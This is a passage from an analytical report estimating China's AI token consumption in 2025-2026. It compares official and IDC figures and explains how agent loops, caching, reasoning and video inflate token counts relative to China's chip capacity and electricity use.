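The market researcher IDC has the best independent count, but its scope is much narrower. It covers tokens that businesses use when they call models through public-cloud services ("model as a service"). IDC puts this market at 114 trillion tokens in 2024, an average of 0.3 trillion a day, and 1,944 trillion in 2025, an average of 5.3 trillion a day.

IDC's figures are consistent with each other. IDC estimates daily use at 1.6 trillion tokens in January 2025 and 9.6 trillion at the end of December. Daily use would average 4.5 trillion if it grew at a constant percentage rate between those points, and 5.6 trillion if it rose in a straight line. The reported average of 5.3 trillion falls between the two. The same check shows a large inconsistency between the official daily and annual figures.

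Volcano Engine had 49.2 percent of this market in the first half of 2025 and 49.5 percent over the full year, according to Cheng's *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market*. For the first half, Caixin Global's *ByteDance's AI Model Nears 50% Share of China's Cloud Market* (2025) puts Alibaba Cloud second with 27 percent and Baidu third with 6.8 percent. The Baidu figure comes from an AI-generated summary and is probably wrong. Other coverage of the same IDC study gave Baidu 17 percent, which leaves 6.8 percent for all the smaller companies combined, so the 6.8 percent seems to be their share, misattributed to Baidu.

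IDC counted about 537 trillion tokens in that half-year, or 3 trillion a day. Alibaba Cloud accounted for about 0.8 trillion a day and Baidu for 0.5 trillion, all from outside customers. The companies ranked below them accounted for 0.2 trillion a day combined. For the full year, IDC ranks the start-up SiliconFlow fourth and China Mobile's cloud fifth, with Tencent, Huawei and China Telecom further down. Zhipu is in the top five by revenue but not by tokens, so it evidently sold fewer tokens at higher prices.

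The official total for 2025 is 21,100 trillion tokens, almost eleven times IDC's. The ratio was nearly the same at the end of December, when the official figure was 100 trillion a day and IDC's was 9.6 trillion. In January 2025, however, IDC's figure for one part of the market was 1.6 trillion, larger than the official "over a trillion" for the whole market, which is another sign that the official series started too low.

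IDC's forecast of 40,000 trillion tokens for 2026 covers a narrower market than the official count of 140 trillion a day, but CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) presents both as measures of China's token use. The forecast averages only 110 trillion a day, which would be a fall from the official March figure if the two covered the same market. For IDC's market, it is an enormous rise. Daily use there was 9.6 trillion at the end of 2025, and even with straight-line growth it would have to reach about 210 trillion by December 2026 to produce the forecast total. IDC warns that growth could fall well short if computing power runs out or if agents and video models disappoint.

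### What fills the gap

Cheng explains that IDC leaves out ByteDance's own products, including the Doubao chatbot and the image and video generator Dreamina. It also leaves out the tokens that Douyin and the office software Lark use internally. According to the company's own figures, Volcano Engine's half of the market came to a little under 5 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025, while Doubao as a whole processed about 60 trillion. Outside customers on the public cloud therefore made up about 8 percent of Doubao's tokens, and ByteDance used most of the other 55 trillion itself.

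Ordinary conversations with the Doubao chatbot can't account for 55 trillion tokens a day. The app had just passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, so each user would have needed 550,000 tokens a day, or 550 questions at 1,000 tokens a question. Doubao's tokens had tripled by mid-2026, while the app's daily users had doubled, to more than 200 million according to a LatePost report cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026).

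Video could account for a good part of the 55 trillion tokens. IDC estimates that generating one video can use ten million tokens or more, and at ten million each, 5.5 million videos a day would use the full amount. Tan named video creation and agents as main causes of the growth in early 2026. ByteDance could also be running its models over posts, comments and advertisements on Douyin, where a moderate number of tokens per item would quickly add up. IDC may also miss some of Volcano Engine's customers, but that alone would account for the whole gap only if IDC missed more than nine-tenths of the tokens used by Volcano Engine's customers.

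Private installations, which government offices, banks and energy companies often choose for security reasons, are the other large category outside IDC's token count. In a joint survey with the state telecoms research academy, IDC estimated that the inference systems Chinese enterprises had built for themselves could support more than 70 trillion tokens a day by February 2026. This is capacity, and actual use may be far lower. But if those systems ran at only 30 percent, they would produce 21 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than the entire amount that the March figures leave for everyone except ByteDance. Either the machines are mostly idle or the official count misses much of their work. (Some may belong to internet companies, whose tokens could be in the count already.)

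艾媒咨询 estimates about 24,600 trillion tokens for 2025, or 67 trillion a day. This is closer to the official annual total than IDC's count is, but it is weak support for that total because the firm gives no method. It forecasts 111,800 trillion for 2026, or 306 trillion a day, nearly three times IDC's forecast. The two firms are evidently measuring different things, and only IDC explains what it measures.

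### A small company's record

Customers of 数据宝, a small reseller in Guizhou, made fewer than 3 billion token calls a day at the beginning of January 2026. By April they were making nearly 12 billion a day, according to Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026). The company's chairman, Tang Hanlin, told 邢 (2026) that daily calls had settled at 40 to 50 billion by late summer, with a one-day peak in the hundreds of billions.

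That is about fifteenfold growth in eight months, much faster than Doubao's, as one would expect from a company starting near zero. About 3,100 companies of this size, each processing 45 billion tokens a day, would together reach 140 trillion. Because the company is a reseller, some or all of its tokens may already be in a larger company's figures.

IDC's examples suggest that use is uneven among customers as well. One education company used up to 200 billion tokens a day at busy times, about 2 percent of IDC's total for the market at the end of 2025. By then, 100 Volcano Engine customers had each used more than a trillion tokens, and by June 2026 more than 200 were each using over a trillion a year. A trillion a year is about 2.7 billion a day, roughly 数据宝's daily volume in January.

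### How concentrated the total is

The sources can best be combined for 2025, because IDC's figures cover that year. The table below divides both official totals for 2025, the daily count at the end of the year and the annual total as a daily average, into four parts each. The second column assumes that Doubao's token count grew steadily between ByteDance's announcements, which gives about 8,500 trillion tokens over the year, or 23 trillion a day.

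| Trillion tokens a day | End of 2025 | Average for 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance: outside customers on its public cloud | 5 | 2.6 | IDC's total and market share |
| ByteDance: own apps and internal use | 55 | 20.7 | Doubao's total minus the row above |
| Other companies: outside customers on public clouds | 5 | 2.7 | IDC |
| Everything else, including other companies' apps and private installations | 35 | 31.8 | Whatever remains |
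| Official total | 100 | 57.8 | National Data Administration |

Token counts in the first three rows grew strongly during 2025, so their year-end values are about two to three times their averages. The last row, which covers other companies' apps and private installations, ended the year at 35 trillion against an average of 32 trillion. Their token use can't have stayed almost flat while everything else multiplied. The small increase therefore reflects the conflict between the official daily and annual totals, which again suggests that the annual total has a wider scope.

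The choice of total changes how concentrated token use appears. ByteDance has 60 percent of the end-of-year count but 40 percent of the annual total, and 36 percent of the 500 trillion reported for June 2026. If those two larger totals use a wider definition, closer to ByteDance's own, about 40 percent is the best estimate of its share of Chinese token use. That estimate relies on an annual total with no published method, but it is more believable than the 86 percent implied by the March figures.

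The market for outside customers is more concentrated, and the evidence for it is better. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, sums the squares of companies' percentage shares. IDC's shares for the first half of 2025, with 17 percent for Baidu, give an index of about 3,450. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. IDC says private installations are spread across more suppliers because public bodies and state companies tend to buy from suppliers in their own region or industry.

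Even if ByteDance's share is 40 percent, its decisions can noticeably change the national figure. If Douyin began running a model over every new video, or Volcano Engine changed how it counts generated video, China's daily token count could rise by tens of trillions without any other company or its customers using AI more.

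## Why AI agents use far more tokens than conversations

More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The figure comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use. CNNIC counts anyone who has used generative AI in the past six months. China had 249 million users in December 2024 and 602 million a year later, according to CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). Dividing the official token counts by these figures gives the average number of tokens per user.

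| Date | Users | Tokens a day | Tokens per user per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | over 1 trillion | 4,000 |
| June 2025 | about 513 million | 30 trillion | 58,000 |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 100 trillion | 166,000 |
| June 2026, if 175 trillion | 700 million | 175 trillion | 250,000 |
| June 2026, if 500 trillion | 700 million | 500 trillion | 714,000 |

(The June 2025 figure assumes that users were 36.5 percent of the population, as CNNIC found. The first row is too low, because the official count for that date was too low. With a more plausible 5 trillion tokens a day, it would be 20,000.)

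In March 2026, China's daily token count was 140 trillion. It had roughly 650 million AI users, including people who had tried a chatbot only once the previous autumn, so the average was about 215,000 tokens per user per day. To reach that average through short conversations, at 1,000 tokens for a question and answer, every user would have had to ask 215 questions a day.

The time people spend in AI apps also rules this out. CNNIC's figures imply that Chinese users spent about 800 million hours in mobile AI apps in December 2025, or 26 million hours a day. If they asked one 1,000-token question every minute, they would use about 1.5 trillion tokens a day, 1.5 percent of the official count. Long conversations use more tokens per question because the app resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one. In a conversation of ten questions, this raises the average from 1,000 tokens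 a question to 5,500. Even then, the apps would use only 8.5 trillion tokens a day.

More frequent use of AI explains only a small part of the growth. Use of AI assistants and AI office apps more than doubled in the year to mid-2026, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (郑, 2026). Over about the same period, the daily token count rose almost sixfold if the 175 trillion figure is right, and almost seventeenfold if the 500 trillion figure is. So either the average use takes far more tokens than it did a year earlier, or most of the new tokens come from outside these apps, and agents would cause both.

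### The agent loop

In a conversation, a person writes each message to the model. An agent is a program that writes most of the messages itself. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery. The agent then works in a loop:

1. The program sends the model its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the programmer's request. Together these form the context.
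2. The model generates a tool call, such as a command to open the file that calculates delivery charges.
3. The program runs the command and adds the model's output and the contents of the file to the context.
4. The program sends the whole context to the model again, and the model generates the next tool call.

The loop continues until the model generates a final answer instead of a tool call. By then, the program may have called the model fifty times to handle a request of perhaps thirty words from the programmer.

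The program has to send everything again because the model keeps nothing between requests, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SMetric*, explain. If the context starts at *c* tokens and each step adds *d* tokens, the first call has *c* input tokens, the second *c + d*, the third *c + 2d*, and so on. Over *n* steps, the total input is:

*n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2*

If a task starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each of 50 steps, the starting tokens account for 500,000 input tokens and the added ones for 2.45 million. The total is 2.95 million, the same as 2,950 short questions. But the context at the last step is only 108,000 tokens long. The rest of the total comes from processing the same tokens again, and each token passes through the model 27 times on average.

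At that size, 140 trillion tokens would cover about 47 million tasks a day, or one for every 14 users, which is far easier to believe than 215 questions for every user.

The number of steps matters most, because the formula squares it. At 100 steps, the same task would use 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many as at 50. At 12 steps, it would use 252,000. 于文渊, technical lead of Alibaba Cloud's model platform Bailian, described the increase from agents as exponential, according to 中国电子报 (2026). The formula gives quadratic growth, which is slower than exponential growth, but a small change in how people use AI can still change the token count a lot.

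Agents can limit this growth by asking the model to summarise the work so far, then continuing from the summary instead of the full context, which Wang and colleagues call compaction. If the agent in the example did this halfway through, its total would fall from 2.95 million tokens to about 1.8 million. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which analyses a day's logs from three agent services, found that the software controlling an agent adds tokens by taking up a significant part of the context and making extra model calls.

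### Cached tokens

A provider can avoid reprocessing the repeated part of the context. When a model processes a token, it computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. These depend only on the token and the text before it, so if a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can load the stored keys and values and process only the text that follows. The input tokens it skips are called cached tokens.

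Agents suit this method well because they mostly add text to the end of the context. In the 50-step example, the model would have to process each of the 108,000 different tokens only once, so the other 96 percent of the input could come from the cache. *DualPath* (2026) reports that in real agents, more than 95 percent of the context typically carries over from one round to the next.

The figure is lower in logs from Alibaba's Bailian platform, a much larger service. Wang and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, collected requests made between 10 a.m. and noon on 29 May 2026 from two computer clusters that serve subscribers to a coding agent. Each cluster had at least thousands of AI chips. In both, more than 80 percent of input tokens repeated text that the cluster had already processed. About two-thirds of this repetition came from earlier steps in the same session,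 and 18 to 20 percent came from standing instructions that many sessions share.

The 80 percent is a maximum, because the calculation assumes unlimited storage. The stored keys and values for a single request of 128,000 tokens take up about 32 gigabytes with Qwen3-32B, a fairly small Alibaba model, so providers delete them after a while. This usually does little harm, since about 90 percent of reuse happens within roughly 100 seconds. But if a user goes to lunch and the provider deletes the cache, the model must process the whole context again when the user returns, although the token count is the same either way.

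Wang and colleagues put the cached share of input at 54 to 62 percent for chat. In DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025, the share was 56 percent.

When use shifts from chat to agents, a total that counts cached tokens in full grows faster than the computing work behind it. Out of 100 input tokens, a chat service processes about 42 from scratch and an agent service about 20. If a country switched entirely from chat to agents and its token count doubled, its computers would process slightly less new input than before. Cached tokens still need some computing, because the model refers back to them for every new token, but providers charge less for them.

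If the 140 trillion tokens all came from 50-step tasks and included cached tokens, the models would have processed about 5 trillion input tokens from scratch. At Bailian's cache rate of 80 percent, they would have processed 28 trillion.

### What studies of coding agents have measured

The most detailed measurements come from programming, where researchers can give many agents the same task and check the results automatically. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent program called OpenHands on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests that show whether a repair works. They ran each problem four times with each of eight models, including Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder from China, for a total of about 16,000 runs.

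The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Most of the difference came from input tokens, as the formula predicts. The 50-step example, which uses 2,950 times as many tokens as a short question, is therefore a reasonable size for a task of this kind. The averages for individual models also support this. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, so each must have averaged more than 1.5 million.

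Token use varied widely even on the same task. On average, the run that used the most tokens out of four used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next, then levelled off as token use increased further. In the runs that used more tokens, agents opened and edited the same files over and over. With the less efficient models, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file.

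Failure was expensive as well. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 the difference was under half a million. A country whose programmers switched from one model to another could therefore see its token count rise by millions per task without solving any more problems. (These models are now old, and newer ones may waste less.)

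Difficulty for humans was a poor guide to token use. Among the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. The models also predicted their own token use poorly and consistently underestimated it.

Two later studies support parts of this. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) varied the code while keeping the agent and task fixed. Input again made up most of the tokens, and runs again differed widely. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) varied the task description, from the raw output of failed tests to a description that included the fix. The wording didn't change how much the runs varied, so vague instructions probably aren't the main cause of that variation.

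Input doesn't always make up such a large share of the tokens. The study of code cleanliness cites an analysis of ChatDev, in which several agents develop software together. Input was only 53.9 percent of ChatDev's tokens, and 59.4 percent of all its tokens went on reviewing code. DeepSeek's service handled 3.6 input tokens for every output token in February 2025. If the model in the 50-step example wrote 300 of the 2,000 tokens that each step adds, the ratio of input to output would be almost 200 to 1.

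Laboratory problems are also more uniform than ordinary use. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) covers two weeks of agent use on a platform with more than 10,000 graphics processors and reports 11.7 million requests in 948,400 sessions, or about 12 per session. The requests are a sample, so real sessions may be longer, but many are much shorter than 50 steps.

The long sessions still use most of the tokens. In the Bailian logs, the top quarter of sessions used more than 80 percent. The formula gives nearly the same share, 80 percent, if one session in four takes 50 steps and the others take 12. A fairly small number of people who leave agents working for hours can therefore have a large effect on the total.

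Some of that work may have no purpose beyond using tokens. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) cites reports of employers that rank staff by token use, and of programmers who respond by giving agents unnecessary tasks. The paper doesn't show how common this is, in China or elsewhere.

### Reasoning, documents, video and AI inside other apps

Tokens per user would have risen even without agents, because many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is made up of ordinary output tokens and can be much longer than the answer, though the user may see only the answer. DeepSeek reported in May 2025 that its R1 model used an average of 23,000 tokens per question on a set of competition mathematics problems after an update, up from 12,000, while accuracy rose from 70 to 87.5 percent. Everyday questions need far less reasoning, so these averages are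 well above typical use.

Reasoning can also add tokens at every step an agent takes. If the model in the 50-step example wrote 500 extra tokens of reasoning at each step, it would produce 25,000 more output tokens. If the agent kept that reasoning in the context, processing it again at later steps would add about 610,000 input tokens, a fifth of the original total. Some agent programs discard old reasoning to avoid these extra input tokens.

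Documents add tokens in a similar way. Someone who asks ten questions about a 20,000-token contract sends the contract to the model ten times, which comes to 200,000 tokens before counting the questions and answers.

Pictures and especially generated video can use far more tokens than text because of how models and billing formulas divide them up. In CNNIC's survey, 47.8 percent of users had used AI to create or edit pictures or video, but that figure doesn't separate pictures from video. Editing a photograph may use about a thousand tokens, while generating a short film may use millions.

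AI features inside other software are harder to see. CNNIC found that 41.4 percent of users had used an assistant built into their phone or tablet, and 22.8 percent had used AI features inside another app. Users spent an average of 35 minutes a month on in-app features, compared with 143 minutes in dedicated AI apps, but time spent on in-app features had grown by almost 70 percent in a year.

The time someone spends reading an answer is a poor measure of the tokens it used. A search engine that summarises five web pages of 3,000 tokens each uses 15,000 tokens for an answer that takes ten seconds to read. Someone who sees that answer may not think of it as using AI, in which case CNNIC's user count would leave them out. Companies also run models on posts, advertisements and customer records without any user asking, which adds tokens but no users.

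The table below estimates how many tokens some of these uses could have added at the end of 2025, when the official count was 100 trillion a day. The numbers of users and hours come from CNNIC, but how often people do each thing is an assumption.

| Use | Assumption | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Chat in mobile AI apps | 26 million hours a day, one question a minute at 5,500 tokens | 8.5 |
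| Summaries, minutes and slides | 196 million users, one 20,000-token document a day | 3.9 |
| Pictures and video | 288 million users, one five-second HD clip a week | 10 |
| Code | 65 million users, one 50-step agent task a week | 27 |

Code has the largest total despite having by far the fewest users. That total depends heavily on the number of steps, and would fall from 27 trillion to about 8 trillion tokens with 25 steps instead of 50. Many of the 65 million users probably just ask a chatbot for a few lines of code, while some professional programmers run agents all day. Still, agents or video can reach tens of trillions of tokens under reasonable assumptions, which is very hard to do with chat.

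### How much of China's growth came from agents

The most direct Chinese evidence comes from 安筱鹏, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud. According to 邢, 安 said at the August data expo in Guiyang that agents had overtaken people in token use in February 2026 and were using five times as many tokens as people by August. That would put agents at about half the total in February and 83 percent in August. If human use had stayed level, the total would have tripled in those six months.

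安 presented this as a change in the industry, but 邢's report doesn't make clear whether the figures cover Alibaba Cloud's customers, all its services or the whole country. Alibaba's cloud customers are mostly businesses and developers, who use agents more than the general public does. The two kinds of use are also hard to separate. If a person types one question into a chatbot and it runs ten searches, a company could count those tokens as either human or automatic.

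With the cached shares that Wang and colleagues found, a ratio of five agent tokens to one human token would fall to about 2.4 to 1 if cached tokens were excluded and only newly processed input were counted. If the ratio grew steadily between February and August, agents would have overtaken people in new input around May, three months later than in the full count.

The Bailian logs show that agents were generating most of the requests in the two clusters by late May. But Alibaba had dedicated those clusters to coding agents, so the logs don't show agents' share of its other traffic. Alibaba Cloud also credited agents with a fifteenfold rise in its revenue from model use in the first five months of 2026, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lifts MaaS revenue with deeper focus on AI coding*. At a forum in July, it promoted agents as the cloud's new "first user", 赵 reported in *阿里云WAIC论坛*.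 The company sells computing power and software for agents, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation, although the revenue suggests that customers really were buying much more.

Other Chinese evidence also suggests that agents increase token use, but doesn't measure by how much. A state television programme in July linked the growth to agents because one instruction can trigger several model calls, according to TechNode. Tan Dai had named agents and video as causes of Doubao's growth, and IDC's high estimate of tokens per video makes video a plausible cause. The contribution of reasoning, documents and AI search to China's total is an inference from how the models work and what people report using them for.

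The best-known example of the shift to agents was OpenClaw, a free program that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It can read files, use websites and run commands, and it works with models from many companies. KrASIA reported that it became popular in China in February 2026 and led model companies to improve their coding models for agents.

OpenClaw can use tokens even when its owner is asleep, because by default it calls the model every half hour to check whether there is anything to do. With a context of 10,000 tokens, that comes to 480,000 tokens a day, more than twice the Chinese average per user in March. A million idle installations would use about half a trillion tokens a day, or 0.3 percent of the national count. OpenClaw could have had a large effect on the total only if people often gave it long tasks.

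It is unclear whether enough of them did so. The official daily count rose by 40 trillion tokens between the end of 2025 and March 2026, equal to about 14 million 50-step tasks a day. But it had been rising almost as fast in late 2025, before OpenClaw became popular. ByteDance's count for Doubao doubled in the first quarter of 2026. If agents caused a sudden jump in Chinese token use that winter, it appears in ByteDance's figures but hardly at all in the national ones.

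## The chips and electricity the tokens require

China had enough AI hardware to process 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. The arithmetic would have taken about 6 percent of the capacity reported for the end of 2025 if the chips ran at peak speed, or 20 to 36 percent at the speeds they reach in practice. The 500 trillion tokens a day reported for June would have left less capacity to spare. Chinese companies still ran short of computing power, and DeepSeek began rationing its free chatbot in November.

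### Reading the input and writing the output

A model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel, stores their keys and values, and produces the first output token. During decoding, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that computing speed usually limits prefill and memory usually limits decoding.

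Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters, stores each in two bytes and uses all of them for every token. It runs on an A800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The A800 can do 312 trillion operations a second and load about 2 trillion bytes a second from its memory. To write one token, the chip must load all 60 gigabytes of parameters, which takes about 30 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.2 milliseconds. The chip therefore calculates for less than 1 percent of the time and spends the rest waiting for data.

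The chip avoids most of this waiting when it reads the input, because it can use the parameters it has loaded on thousands of tokens at once. Providers get some of the same benefit in the second stage by writing answers for many users in a batch. With about 150 requests in the batch, the arithmetic in the example would take as long as the loading. But every request needs memory for its own keys and values, and a larger batch makes each user wait longer for the next token.

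Batching is harder with most large Chinese models because they are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but different tokens use different parts. The chips may have to load nearly all 671 billion for a large batch, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025).

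In a test by LMSYS, the open-source group behind the serving software SGLang, chips ran closer to their rated speed when reading input than when writing output. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per server of eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so these rates work out to about 49 percent of the chips' rated 16-bit speed for reading and 21 percent for writing. The system was carefully tuned, so ordinary services probably do worse.

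### Operations per token

For each token, a model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 30 billion active parameters therefore needs about 60 billion operations per token.

Thirty billion active parameters is a reasonable middle value for the Chinese models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 had 37 billion, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 had 32 billion each, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had 22 billion. ByteDance matters most because of its share of the token total, and its Seed1.5-Thinking model had 20 billion.

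Newer models extend the range in both directions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Pro model with 49 billion active parameters and a Flash model with 13 billion. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the successor to Flash uses 16 billion parameters to write a token and 8 billion to read one. DeepSeek chose this design because agents had increased the share of input in its workload. The model came out in September 2026, so 8 billion is a very low estimate for March.

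The two-operations rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Qin and colleagues give a formula for the first stage that includes it:

*operations = l × (4n²d + 22nd²)*

Here *n* is the number of input tokens, *l* is the number of layers in the model and *d* is their width. For Llama 3 70B, an American model with 80 layers of width 8,192, the second term is about 118 billion operations per token, fairly close to the 140 billion the rule gives. The first term, for attention, grows with the square of the input length. It adds 27 percent at 12,000 tokens, roughly the average input in a sample of Kimi conversations, and doubles the number of operations at about 45,000. An input of 108,000 tokens, the length reached in the 50-step agent task, would take almost three times as many operations as the rule gives.

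Recent models have largely removed this problem by comparing each token with only a selection of the earlier text. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. In V4.1-Flash, increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation needed to generate each token by only a quarter.

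Cached tokens push the estimate the other way, because the model doesn't have to process them from scratch.

Generated video is the largest uncertainty. A video generator typically refines the whole clip over many passes, so each billed token can take many times the usual two operations per parameter. If a tenth of the 140 trillion tokens were video and each needed 20 passes through a model of the same size, the total computation would almost triple.

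### China's computing capacity

The official statistic for AI computing capacity is the sum of the rated speeds of the country's AI chips, in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a quintillion operations a second, or 1,000 PFLOPS, the unit some officials use. Zhou and Tang (2026) specify in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* that the June 2026 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek uses for much of its arithmetic.

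The table combines the official token counts with the capacity figures. The June 2025 capacity figure comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), the December figure from 刘, the March 2026 figure from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and the June figure from Zhou and Tang.

| End of | Capacity (EFLOPS) | Tokens a day | EFLOPS per trillion daily tokens |
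|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 30 trillion | 26 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 100 trillion | 16 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 140 trillion | 13 |
| June 2026, if 175 trillion | 2,185 | 175 trillion | 12 |
| June 2026, if 500 trillion | 2,185 | 500 trillion | 4 |

The capacity figures also differ somewhat. The ministry gave 2,185 EFLOPS for June, while Internet Info Agency reported a figure of 2,400 from Hu Jianbo of the National Institute of Data Development. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) puts the ministry's count at 2,592 by the end of September. The 10 percent difference between the first two figures hardly matters here, because the uncertainty about tokens is much larger.

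The last column fell quickly in 2025 and more slowly in early 2026, and the 175 trillion figure would continue that trend. At 500 trillion, each unit of capacity would have handled three times as many tokens in June as in March. Idle chips could have made this possible, but such a jump is another reason to suspect that the 500 trillion figure is based on a wider definition.

### The share of capacity the tokens need

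At 140 trillion tokens a day, models process 1.62 billion tokens a second. At 60 billion operations per token, that takes 97 EFLOPS of useful computing, which is 6.1 percent of the capacity at the end of 2025 and 5.2 percent of the March capacity. The table repeats the calculation for the low and high parameter counts and for 500 trillion tokens a day.

| Active parameters | 140 trillion a day | Share of 1,590 EFLOPS | 500 trillion a day | Share of 2,185 EFLOPS |
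|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 26 EFLOPS | 1.6% | 93 EFLOPS | 4.2% |
| 30 billion | 97 EFLOPS | 6.1% | 347 EFLOPS | 16% |
| 49 billion | 159 EFLOPS | 10% | 567 EFLOPS | 26% |

These shares assume that chips run at full rated speed all day, which never happens. DeepSeek's service gives a more realistic figure, because the company published both its server and token counts. On the day in February 2025 when it processed 776 billion tokens, it used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's account. That comes to 428 million tokens per chip per day.

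At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would occupy about 327,000 H800 chips. Their combined rating is 324 EFLOPS, which is 20 percent of the capacity at the end of 2025 and more than three times the share in the simple estimate.

This calculation includes the 342 billion tokens DeepSeek read from its cache. If the national total leaves out cached tokens, the fair comparison is with the 434 billion tokens DeepSeek processed from scratch, and the 140 trillion would take 36 percent of the country's capacity.

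By the same comparison, 500 trillion tokens a day would use 53 percent of the June 2026 capacity if the total includes cached tokens and 95 percent if it excludes them. The higher figure would leave almost nothing for training or for the cameras, factories and recommendation systems that also run on AI chips. But a model like V4.1-Flash needs about a third of V3's operations per token, so more efficient models could reduce the 95 percent to roughly a third of capacity. The hardware doesn't rule out 500 trillion, but a total that large is hard to believe if it excludes cached tokens and comes from older models.

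### Rated and usable capacity

DeepSeek's chips did useful arithmetic at about 21 percent of their rated speed, counting only new tokens. Part of the loss came from waiting for memory and part from uneven demand. The company used 278 servers at the busiest time and moved some to research and training at night. A provider that can't find other work for its chips will leave them idle at night but still need them the next day.

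Some capacity is also underused because of where it is or who controls it. Use of AI computing centres varies widely and is weakest in those built by local governments or state-owned investment platforms, according to the state telecoms research academy's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). The academy says that training a large general model takes a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips, while a centre of a few hundred PFLOPS is enough to run models. A small centre could therefore help produce the country's tokens, but it would need customers, software and engineers as well as chips.

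The 71.4 percent that the ministry gave for June is, in the original Chinese, the *shangjialü*, the share of rack space that holds equipment, including idle servers. It does not measure how busy the chips are, although Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) translates it into Korean as an "operating rate".

The 71.4 percent figure also covers all data centres, including those without AI chips. China had more than 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If 71.4 percent were occupied, about 3.9 million stood empty. Multiplying the AI capacity by 71.4 percent would therefore not give the capacity in use, because the EFLOPS figure measures the capacity of chips, and empty racks contain none.

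EFLOPS are also a poor measure of how fast a country can generate tokens. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on computing speed, and its 16-bit rating is 148 trillion operations a second, about 15 percent of the H800's. But it loads data from memory slightly faster than the H800, so it may generate tokens about as quickly while adding only a seventh as much to the national statistic.

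### How much electricity the tokens use

A computing centre can have too little electricity to run all its chips. *Position* (2026) gives a centre's maximum tokens per second as the lower of two values: usable computing speed divided by operations per token, and the power that reaches the chips divided by energy per token.

If each token takes 1 joule, 140 trillion tokens a day require an average of 1.6 gigawatts, about the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors. Cooling and other equipment would raise the total to 2.3 gigawatts, based on Huanqiu's report that Chinese data centres used 1.42 times as much electricity as their computers alone in mid-2025.

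Recent studies suggest that 1 joule per token is a little high for an efficient service and much too low for an inefficient one. In October 2025 a vendor tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on eight H20 chips, and *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025) reports a best result of 0.16 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, or 0.58 joules per token. The system used 2.6 joules per token with 64 short requests at once and 18.6 with a single request. The results imply a power draw of under 3 kilowatts, so the vendor probably measured only the chips, not the whole server.

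DeepSeek's own service was probably more efficient. A server with eight H800 chips draws at most about 10 kilowatts, so the 227 servers used at most about 0.25 joules per token, counting cached tokens.

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates a still lower figure. It estimates 0.45 joules per input token and 0.37 per output token for a model with 120 billion parameters. Its estimates are proportional to the number of parameters, so a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 0.1 joules per token. This is probably too low for a mixture-of-experts model, because the per-token formula leaves out the energy used to move data from memory.

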